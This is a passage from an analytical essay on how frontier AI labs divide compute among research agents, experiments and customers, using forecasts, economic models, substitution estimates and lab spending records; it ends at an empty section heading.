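The formula doesn't cover research agents, because their compute goes towards future models rather than training the current one or serving its users. A useful discovery can improve all of those future models. The formula also takes the model's quality as given, while the agents are meant to raise it. A lab could keep T and I equal for every product and still run as many research agents as it liked, so parity between T and I is not evidence against agents using more compute than customers.

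### A race in which small leads compound

The argument for a shift towards research is that automated research changes the inputs in the worked example. Each day of lead would be worth more, even if the lead lasted no longer. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one a month behind the other. If AI then triples the speed of research, as Agent-2 does for OpenBrain, the leader makes as much progress in that month as it used to make in three, so the difference between the two labs' models is about three times as large. If research were ten times as fast, the difference would equal about ten months of progress at the old speed.

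The lead may also grow if rivals can't copy what the leader does, because a better model helps more with building the next one. Keeping the model private makes copying harder. A lab that expects its lead to grow has reason to accept lower sales now, and so does a rival that fears being left behind.

This depends on the leader's extra speed outweighing two effects that shrink its lead. New ideas get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, and a follower can often save effort because it knows what has already worked. If these effects are stronger, the lead of the lab in the example again lasts a year or two.

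Anthropic appears to take the compounding seriously. In October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop" as the core business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Closing the loop here means recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic writes there that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that current trends lead to it "given enough compute".

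A prospectus is better evidence than a blog post, because investors can sue over misleading statements. For the same reason, companies also use it to list anything that might go wrong, and a warning about losing to competitors is standard. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose. A calculation of future profits therefore doesn't fully describe how it should choose between customers and research.

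The plan doesn't specify which kind of research would get the chips. The loop includes training and experiments as well as agents, and a lab could close the loop even if its agents used only a small part of its compute. The plan is therefore better evidence for a rising research share than for a rising agent share. Anthropic also still wants revenue from customers. Forlini notes that the prospectus describes the company as trying to further improve its ratio of revenue to compute. Moving chips to research would lower that ratio, at least at first.

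Anthropic's finances could justify either waiting for research to pay off or seeking revenue sooner. Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, so it can afford to wait. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, and will need very large revenues to pay for it.

### The case for ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give the most direct argument that labs will use more computing power for customers than for their own research agents. They think AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and that labs will make more money by automating those jobs than by automating research.

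Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and private and public research together for about 0.4, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. American employers spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company selling automated work has a far larger market outside research. Most of the benefit of research also goes to people other than the company that paid for it.

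Erdil and Barnett also expect research to be hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of fourteen tasks that medical scientists do, including just one of the five most important. The rest need laboratory work, cooperation with other people or the ability to manage long projects. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

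They make an exception for the possibility that AI research speeds itself up, but they think this speedup is unlikely to go far because new ideas are of limited use without compute to test them. They also point out that programmers have been automating their own work for decades without scientific progress accelerating dramatically.

The conclusion about labs assumes that research will be worth about as much to a lab as it has been to the economy. There is good reason to doubt this, because when a lab gets ahead, part of its profit comes from customers who leave its rivals. That profit adds little to national productivity, but the lab still gains all of it. In a close race, a lab's return on research could therefore be higher than society's, even though many of the benefits go to others.

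Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Labs have detailed records of how their own researchers work, pay those researchers very high salaries, and need no regulator's permission to replace them with software. The historical evidence about programming is also out of date. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, automation now has an effect that Erdil and Barnett did not see in earlier tools.

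This weakens their argument about the order of automation less. An agent that can run a research project from start to finish can probably also do a lot of office work that customers will pay for. So even if AI research is among the first jobs that AI can do, customers' demand should grow soon afterwards, and a lab that keeps its agents to itself will give up a lot of money.

The essay also concerns the whole economy, not just a few labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Ordinary companies could automate their work with models that run on other chips, even if the leading labs used most of theirs for research.

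### A planner without rivals

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) includes the choice between training and inference. More training compute increases the share of work tasks that AI can do, and more inference compute increases the number of digital workers available for those tasks. The model calculates the path of investment that gives people the most consumption over time, giving less weight to consumption further in the future.

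*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that GATE allocates about 90% of compute to training in both 2024 and 2025, even though everything in GATE ultimately serves consumption. Part of the difference from Dean's 40% may be that GATE counts experiments as training, but adding experiments and synthetic data to Dean's figure raises it to only about 65%. A likely reason for GATE's high figure is that running many copies of a model is of little use when the model can do few tasks.

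Much later, the result reverses. Once AI can do every task on GATE's fixed list, more training can't add any more tasks, so training compute drops to zero and all compute goes to running AI. Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions about this stage are probably poor, since AI may go on to do valuable things that no human can do.

Both results come from the assumption that a single benevolent planner makes all the decisions. Epoch AI chose this to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. But a planner who runs the whole economy gains nothing by taking customers from a rival and has no reason to keep a model secret. Competing labs might also each pay for the same research, which the planner would pay for only once. *GATE* has no setting for a race between labs, though it has an optional one for the opposite problem, in which investors put too little into research because others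 get some of the benefits.

The model also divides compute only into training and inference, with no separate category for research agents. It can therefore help estimate when training stops being worthwhile, but not whether agents will use more compute than customers.

### Trends and shortages

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends current trends to 2030. It predicts that a model's lifetime inference will probably use about as much compute as its training, and that growth in inference is unlikely to hold back growth in training. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest runs in 2030 would use about a thousand times as much as those in 2025.

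These trends are hard to sustain together. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 2.3 times a year, or 64-fold in five years, while the largest training runs are on course to grow a thousandfold in the same period. A single run uses about 2.5% of the world's capacity today and would use nearly 40% in 2030, unless runs became much longer. So either the largest runs will grow more slowly, or one lab will need a very large share of the world's chips. The slowdown may already have started, if Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that no run has been much larger than GPT-4.5's. If training runs stop growing while customer demand keeps rising, customers could end up with far more than an equal share of computing power.

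The report's method assumes that the forces behind past growth will continue, but Epoch AI lists substantial automation of research as one of the most credible reasons they might not. Its parity forecast therefore describes what happens without the shift, and is weak evidence about whether the shift will occur.

A later projection gives a stronger reason to expect customers to keep their share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, the world could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to read for each request. Potential demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as employees at Meta or Apple do.

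The supply of computing power is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices appears to be growing about tenfold. If this continues, prices for the best models will rise, raising the profit from each chip that serves customers. In the worked example, the lab needed about 2.3 days of extra progress to justify taking 10,000 chips away from customers. If the profit per chip doubled to $70,000, the lab would need about 4.6 days.

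Epoch AI is cautious about the tenfold figure, which is based on total token counts from Google and across the industry. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small models. More efficient models could also meet much of the demand with fewer chips.

Even if prices do rise, labs could respond in opposite ways. A lab that wants as much profit as possible would give more chips to customers. A lab that sees sales mainly as a way to fund research could raise the same money with fewer chips serving customers and use the rest for itself. Dean's forecast for 2027 looks more like the second case, with revenue per chip almost doubling while customers' share of chips falls.

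### What OpenAI told investors

The labs' own financial plans show what they expect to spend, or at least what they want investors to expect. Sri Muppidi of The Information reported OpenAI's projections of its revenue, research compute costs and inference costs for 2025 to 2030. OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $55 billion to $60 billion in 2027, with further growth after that. It expected spending on research compute to grow more and more slowly, with the levelling off visible within two or three years. Research and development as a whole would still cost about 45% of revenue in 2030, but around $40 billion of that would go to things other than compute, mostly pay.

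If revenue keeps rising while research compute levels off, customers will probably get a growing share of the chips, unless each chip that serves them earns much more than before, as in Dean's forecast. A company that expected research to become ever more profitable as AI took it over would presumably plan to keep increasing its research compute quickly.

The plan assumes that the value of another research chip will fall relative to the value of another customer. But OpenAI also had a reason to show investors slower growth in research spending, because they want to know when the company will stop losing money and slower growth brings that date closer. Annual budgets are also easy to revise. If a new model turned out to be excellent at research, OpenAI could move chips from customers to research without increasing its total spending on compute.

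## How many research agents are worth running

A lab that moves chips from customers to research still has to divide them between agents and experiments. Agents can propose ideas and write code, but the lab usually finds out whether an idea works by training models with and without it, which uses chips that could otherwise run agents.

Suppose a lab has 100 chips for research. Agents running on one chip produce one experiment a day, and each experiment occupies nine chips for a day. Running agents on ten chips therefore keeps the other 90 busy, and using an eleventh for agents would only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run. If the agents become twice as productive, the lab needs only about five chips for them and can use the other five for experiments.

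Real research is more flexible. Agents with time to spare can think harder about which experiment to run, get more out of old results, or find a smaller test that answers the same question. More agents can therefore partly substitute for experiments, and the number of agents worth running depends on how well they do so.

### Dividing chips between agents and experiments

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let A be the chips that run agents, E the chips that run experiments, and b the research labour that one chip of agents provides. A standard formula for research output is

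R = [α(bA)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = (bA)^α × E^(1−α). When σ is 0, the lab needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, as in the queue example. If σ is 1 or less, a lab without experiments makes no progress at all. If σ is above 1, it can make some progress by thought alone.

The lab has a fixed number of research chips, so A + E is constant. It gets the most research when one more chip would add the same amount in either use. Differentiating R with respect to A and to E, and cancelling the factors they share, gives

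α × b^((σ−1)/σ) × A^(−1/σ) = (1−α) × E^(−1/σ)

Collecting A and E on one side and raising both sides to the power σ gives the best split:

A/E = (α/(1−α))^σ × b^(σ−1)

Better agents have two opposite effects on this ratio. Each chip running agents does more work, which is a reason to run more agents. But the lab then has more labour for each experiment it can run, so additional labour is worth less. The first effect is stronger if σ is above 1, and the second if σ is below 1.

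This table shows the share of research chips that agents should get when α is one half:

| Labour per chip (b) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 99% |

Even at σ = 0.5, the lab ends up with more research labour when b rises from 1 to 4. The agents lose a third of their chips but do 2.7 times as much work.

Agents can also improve by learning to do tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes this from doing more research per unit of compute. The formula above doesn't include people, so taking over their tasks is more like an increase in α, which raises the agents' share whatever σ is. The agents' share of research chips could therefore grow while they are replacing people and shrink afterwards.

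### What a ratio of 6 to 35 implies

In Dean's forecast, the leading lab uses 1 chip to run agents for every 4 it uses for experiments in 2024. The ratio rises to 4 for every 6 in 2026, then falls to 6 for every 14 in early 2027 and 6 for every 35 at the end of that year.

Dean did not use the formula, but it shows which assumptions would produce these numbers. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the ratio of agents to experiments falls by a factor of 2.5. If σ were 0.5, this would be the right response to agents becoming about six times as productive per chip. Dean's agents produce only about 1.5 times as many tokens per chip by then, but they have also improved from excellent programmers to superintelligence, so a sixfold gain looks far too small. If they became a thousand times as productive, a σ of about 0.87 would produce the same fall. Dean's table therefore fits a σ somewhat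 below 1.

To see what this means for customers, suppose a lab starts from Dean's late-2027 split, with 6% of its compute for agents, 35% for experiments and 13% for customers. Its agents then become four times as productive per chip, and it keeps the same 41% for agents and experiments together:

| σ | Agents | Experiments | Customers | Agent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 38% | 13% | 20% |
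| 1 | 6% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| 2 | 17% | 24% | 13% | 56% |

The agents use more compute than the customers only when σ is 2. A value slightly above 1 wouldn't be enough in practice, because at σ = 1.1 the agents would have to become more than 20,000 times as productive before they used as much compute as the customers.

### Estimates of substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate σ for AI research. Here σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if labs can easily replace people with experiments,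 they should have started using much more compute per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and experiments good substitutes. They also tested a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models have grown faster than computation has become cheaper, so each such experiment has become more expensive relative to pay. Labs nevertheless spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests they could not easily do without the experiments. In this version, σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the queue example.

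Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The baseline uses somewhat better data, but if it were the right description, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, and the adjustment changed it completely.

The data on research compute are the weakest, since the companies don't publish them. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the error wouldn't affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both. The problem is worse in the second version, whose estimate is supposed to come from changes in the number of large experiments a lab can run, because the assumption keeps that number constant.

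The ratio itself is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to things other than final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's ratio would put that share at 25%. Part of the gap comes from how the share is defined, since the 90% includes every training run that didn't directly produce a public model.

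The choice between agents and experiments depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and the baseline estimate of 2.58 is less secure on this point than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in a different way, the estimate fell to 0.89. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but better agents should get fewer chips if σ is 0.89 and many more if it is 2.58. Neither 0.89 nor 1.49 is statistically distinguishable from 1.

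All these estimates are also based on human researchers, who were scarce and expensive. A lab with hundreds of thousands of agents would have far more labour per experiment than any of the companies in the data, and substitution may be much harder at that ratio.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose that labs give randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the additional labour would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

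A lab's research budget would also indicate how valuable the lab believes more agents would be. If the lab spends that budget efficiently, the share that goes to agents equals the percentage by which 1% more agent labour would increase its research effort. But Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on inference for research.

Their calculations do suggest how large that share would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Based on older estimates of how well running more copies substitutes for a better model, a one-point rise in the index is equivalent to running roughly 15 to 30% more agents. To sustain the acceleration, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Agents would then have to account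 for at least half of the lab's combined spending on researchers, experiments and agents. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, agents get only 15% of the compute for agents and experiments.

However, Cunningham and colleagues also get a rough estimate of about 9% per point from the productivity gains that AI engineers report. By the same arithmetic, agents would already need to account for 30% or more of research spending, which seems too high. Engineers may be exaggerating their gains. Better models may also help in ways that more copies of an old model can't, for example by choosing better experiments.

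### When models choose better experiments

"Research taste" is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. It also quotes AI 2027's warning that without better selection of experiments, automated research would hit "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

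*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of taste that concerns experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. In each attempt, the model being tested reads the task and describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every attempt, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next. It never runs experiment code itself, so its score depends on its choices and not on its programming.

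For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two people attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Everyone had 40 hours of computation on the chip and 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best human needed 2.3 times as much experiment compute as the best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, if an expert took the full 40 hours to reach a result, the model would take about 17. For the leading models, this ratio had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

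The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores about every 15 months over the whole period, without accelerating. So models have become much faster at reaching an expert's result, but their progress beyond it has been slower. The tasks also give quick, clear feedback, which a lab doesn't have when deciding on the design of its next large model.

Models look weaker at judging which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. It estimated that experienced researchers agree with one another on 77% of the pairs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong, rather than the results of the research. But if a lab chooses the wrong project, its agents' experiments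 are wasted even if they are well designed.

For any one research question, better taste clearly saves experiment compute. Its effect on a lab's total demand is less obvious. If t is the amount that the lab learns from each unit of experiment compute, the best split becomes

A/E = (α/(1−α))^σ × (b/t)^(σ−1)

Better taste moves the split in the opposite direction from higher productivity. Doubling t would move Dean's late-2027 split from 6 and 35 to about 8 and 33 if σ is 0.5, or to about 3 and 38 if σ is 2. If b and t grow at the same rate, the split stays the same. If superintelligent agents became a thousand times as productive and learned a hundred times as much from each experiment, Dean's table would fit a σ of about 0.6 instead of the earlier estimate of 0.87.

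But a lab can also move more chips from serving customers to research. If experiments are what limits its research, doubling taste nearly doubles the progress from each additional research chip. In the previous section's worked example, a 15% increase would have been enough to make research the better use of the chips. The gain would be smaller if rivals' models improved equally, because rivals could then catch up more easily. Still, results like Jaffe and Sherburn's are a reason to expect labs to want more chips for research, even though each finding takes fewer.

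### How the AI Futures Model treats the bottleneck

The model that the AI 2027 team used for its dates counted only labour as an input to progress, even though Dean's forecast, published alongside AI 2027, treated experiment compute as the main constraint in 2027. The team's newer model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), includes both labour and experiment compute.

In the new model, better coding lets a lab carry out its experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. Coding improvements matter less as the lab runs short of experiment compute, so taste can have a larger effect later on. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before. This happened in 38% of the simulations that used the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, and allowed for his uncertainty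 about them. With his central estimates, each doubling would instead take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved.

The changes moved the dates considerably. The old model's central estimate for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a lab's programming as well as its best engineers and much faster, was January 2027. The new model's was December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about one of these five years to including experiment compute. Another two come from a smaller effect of partial automation on research, one from slower growth in the leading lab's compute and staff, and one from changes to other parameters. (If progress in AI's coding ability were steady instead of speeding up, the old model would have given September 2028, and the difference would be a little over three years.)

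The forecasts have since moved part of the way back. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues put his median for fully automated coding at mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project made two changes relevant to how labs use chips. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves by about a tenth, after seeing early results from Jaffe and Sherburn's work. The project also began to model the training a lab has to do before it can benefit from a discovery. This training competes with running agents for chips, and including it made the fastest scenarios less likely.

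When Jaffe and Sherburn put their final results into the model, the probability that taste alone would keep research accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution. It assumes that their tasks are representative of work at the leading labs, and that taste will keep doubling every three months, a trend based on less than a year of data.

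In the AI Futures Model, labs cannot change the kind of research they do. Lifland expects that a lab with a vast amount of AI labour would move towards research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. Agents can take just minutes to test a faster way of running the same calculation, while testing a new model design may need a large training run. That shift would make σ higher over several years than over a few months, which would be a reason to run more agents than Dean expects.

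Cunningham and colleagues point out a limit to this. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, more thought can at most double its speed. Once agents have used up the improvements that take little computing power to test, the lab again has to run experiments that take a lot. Agents might therefore take an unusually large share of research chips for a year or two before the share falls again.

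### Are chips for agents scarce?

A shortage of chips could also limit how many agents a lab runs. But in October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers. One percent of that compute would run hundreds of thousands, roughly as many as the 300,000 copies Dean expects at the leading lab in early 2027.

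According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. At 12 gigawatts, it could run about six times as many workers of the same kind as in 2025, and more with newer, more efficient chips. A lab that size could run a very large research department on a small part of its compute. If it keeps the agents' share low, that is probably because extra chips would be worth more running experiments or serving customers.

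Denain and colleagues add that the digital workers of 2025 could do only a narrow set of tasks. That limit has weakened but remains. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Many agents that can't finish a project unaided may be worth less to a lab than a few that can.

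The number of agents is also a poor guide to how much compute they will use, because a lab can let each of them think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn let models use as many tokens to plan their experiments as the time limit allowed, but an attempt by Opus 5.5 still cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human expert. They suggest that spending as much on the model as on the expert could improve its results substantially. If it did, a lab might use many times more compute per agent to get more out of scarce experiments, and agents could take a larger share of its chips even if the lab ran no more of them.

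## What spending records show, and who pays

No leading lab regularly publishes a breakdown of its compute spending. However, Epoch AI has estimated how four developers split theirs between research and customers, using press reports of leaked figures and documents that two of the companies published when they listed their shares. The table compares these estimates, and a more recent figure for Anthropic, with the research share that Dean forecast for the leading lab.

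| Lab and period | Research compute | Customer compute | Research share | AI 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 65% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.5 billion | $8.8 billion | 46% | 68% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 68% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6 billion or more | under $3 billion | about 67% or more | 70% |
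| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 68% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 68% |

### OpenAI moved towards its customers

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors that September. OpenAI put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion. The last figure was only part of the year's research bill, because OpenAI was spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion and added training compute to get $5 billion for research of all kinds. Research's share of total compute spending would be 69% without the doubling, and 77% if the cost were spread over three years.

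The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a later report in The Information that put inference and hosting at $2.4 billion, which would lower the research share to 68%.

For 2025, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute as $16.3 billion. Sevilla and colleagues work out the customers' part from revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%. The margin here is the share of revenue left after paying for inference, so inference cost

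$13.1 billion × (1 − 0.33) = $8.8 billion

That leaves $7.5 billion for research. If the margin were five points higher or lower, the research share would change by about four points. The estimate is more uncertain than that, because Sevilla and colleagues assume elsewhere that only 40% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, which would put research at 60%. Epoch AI describes the 2025 split as roughly even.

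The research share fell in 2025 on any of these figures, whereas Dean expected it to rise slightly. OpenAI's spending on compute for research grew by half in a year, while its spending on compute for customers grew almost fivefold.

This doesn't mean selling output had become more profitable than research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50% of the inference spending in 2025 served free users. OpenAI could move the chips that serve them to research without losing any subscription revenue at first. It would lose some revenue later, because free users are its main form of advertising and it has started showing some of them ads.

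### Anthropic moved towards research

Epoch AI based its 2025 estimate for Anthropic on projections that The Information reported that December. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI takes to mean all research compute. It also expected a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative because it is unclear exactly what the reported figures include. The revenue projection was close to Anthropic's audited figure of $4.6 billion.

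Anthropic's prospectus provides much better data for 2026. The next table combines the first-half totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) with the third-quarter results that Anthropic added in November, reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The quarterly compute costs follow from growth rates in Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026).

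| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In the last quarter of 2025, revenue per dollar of compute was only $0.69, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

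As Downing reported, serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, or under $3 billion. Palazzolo's reading of the prospectus, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, fits this. If the 85% margin it highlights is what remains of first-half revenue after the cost of serving customers, that cost was about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill.

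Customers' share of compute fell from about 40% to about 30% at Anthropic while it rose at OpenAI. Anthropic's business still grew. In the first half of 2026, its revenue ran at seven times the 2025 rate, and its spending on compute for customers ran at about twice the 2025 rate. Each dollar spent on that compute brought in about $1.70 in 2025 and at least $5.50 in early 2026.

More efficient models may explain much of the increase. According to Podcast Digest's notes on an interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao (*Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*), a new generation of models now typically costs a third as much to serve as the previous one. If prices stayed the same, one such generation would raise the $1.70 to about $5.

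Dean's forecast for 2027 depends on a similar increase, to seven or eight dollars of revenue per dollar of customer compute. Anthropic came fairly close to that ratio in early 2026, when its customer share was not far from the 28% that Dean forecast for the year.

The increase may not last. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

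It is harder to tell who used the compute that Anthropic added in the third quarter. Its compute bill rose by $4.3 billion. If serving customers still cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the first half, only about $1 billion of the increase went to serving them. But Anthropic had limited customers' use earlier in the year, and it may have rented extra chips to lift those limits.

### Two small labs with few customers

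MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, so their figures are more reliable than the 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their research shares are also the highest in the table, at 79% and 95%.

In the first half of 2025, Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and spent almost seven times as much on research compute. Automated research isn't needed to explain this, because a young lab has to train a model before it has anything to sell. Its research share therefore starts high and usually falls as customers arrive, as OpenAI's did in 2025. Anthropic is the more interesting case because its research share rose while its sales were growing very fast.

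### Dollars, chips and dates

Dean's forecast is about shares of chips, but most of these records show shares of spending. The two match only if a dollar buys as many chips for research as for customers. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, half of its compute bill, on short-term contracts. Rijo quotes the company as saying these cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. If short-term chips cost twice as much and served only customers, while long-term chips served only research, customers would account for half of the spending but only a third of the chips.

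The figures being compared also have to be for the same date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch calculated how many chips of each generation could run on the roughly 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI said its data centres drew. A separate calculation from cloud spending gave 1.64 million.

But OpenAI spent its $16.3 billion over the whole year, and it started the year with far fewer chips than it had at the end. Dividing the spending by the year-end stock gives about $1.07 per H100e per hour, roughly half the usual rental price. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily from Epoch AI's estimate of 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, it averaged about 900,000 in 2025, which gives a much more plausible $2.07.

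That average is close to the 1 million H100e that Dean forecast for the leading lab in 2025, but Dean misjudged how OpenAI would divide its compute. At the spending split above, around 500,000 H100e went to customers, compared with the 300,000 Dean forecast, and a little over 400,000 went to research, compared with a forecast of 680,000.

Annual totals can also hide changes during the year. Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute in the first half of 2025, about a third of the $6.8 billion reported for the whole year, so its 2025 split mostly reflects the second half.

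The comparison is also distorted because OpenAI's figures leave out cloud-hosted inference, while Anthropic's include it. Epoch AI's high estimate is that the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models equalled a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet in both years. At that level, counting them would lower OpenAI's research share from 74% to 59% in 2024 and from 46% to 37% in 2025. The share would still fall between the two years, and the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would be wider.

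OpenAI may not be the right lab to compare with AI 2027's leader. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.58 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and the uncertainty is large enough that it may have had more than OpenAI. Google doesn't report how DeepMind divides this computing power among different uses.

### A rough agent share for Anthropic

None of these splits separates research agents from other research. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposes compute allocation as a public measure of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

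Combining this with the first-half accounts gives a rough agent share. If research took 67% of Anthropic's compute and customers 33%, AI-driven research used 12% of 67%, or 8% of the total, and

agent share = 8 ÷ (8 + 33) = 20%

If customers took only 27%, the agent share would be about 25%. Dean's AI 2027 forecast was 13% for 2026 and 23% for early 2027, so Anthropic may be slightly ahead of it. Its customers would still be using three or four times as much compute as its agents.

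The 12% may not measure exactly the same thing as Dean's figure, though. If it includes experiments that agents started, running the agents themselves took less than 12%, perhaps much less. If it leaves out agents that assist with projects led by people, running agents took more. The calculation also combines a figure for one week with a figure for half a year, and one measured in chips with one measured in money.

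### What the accounts leave out

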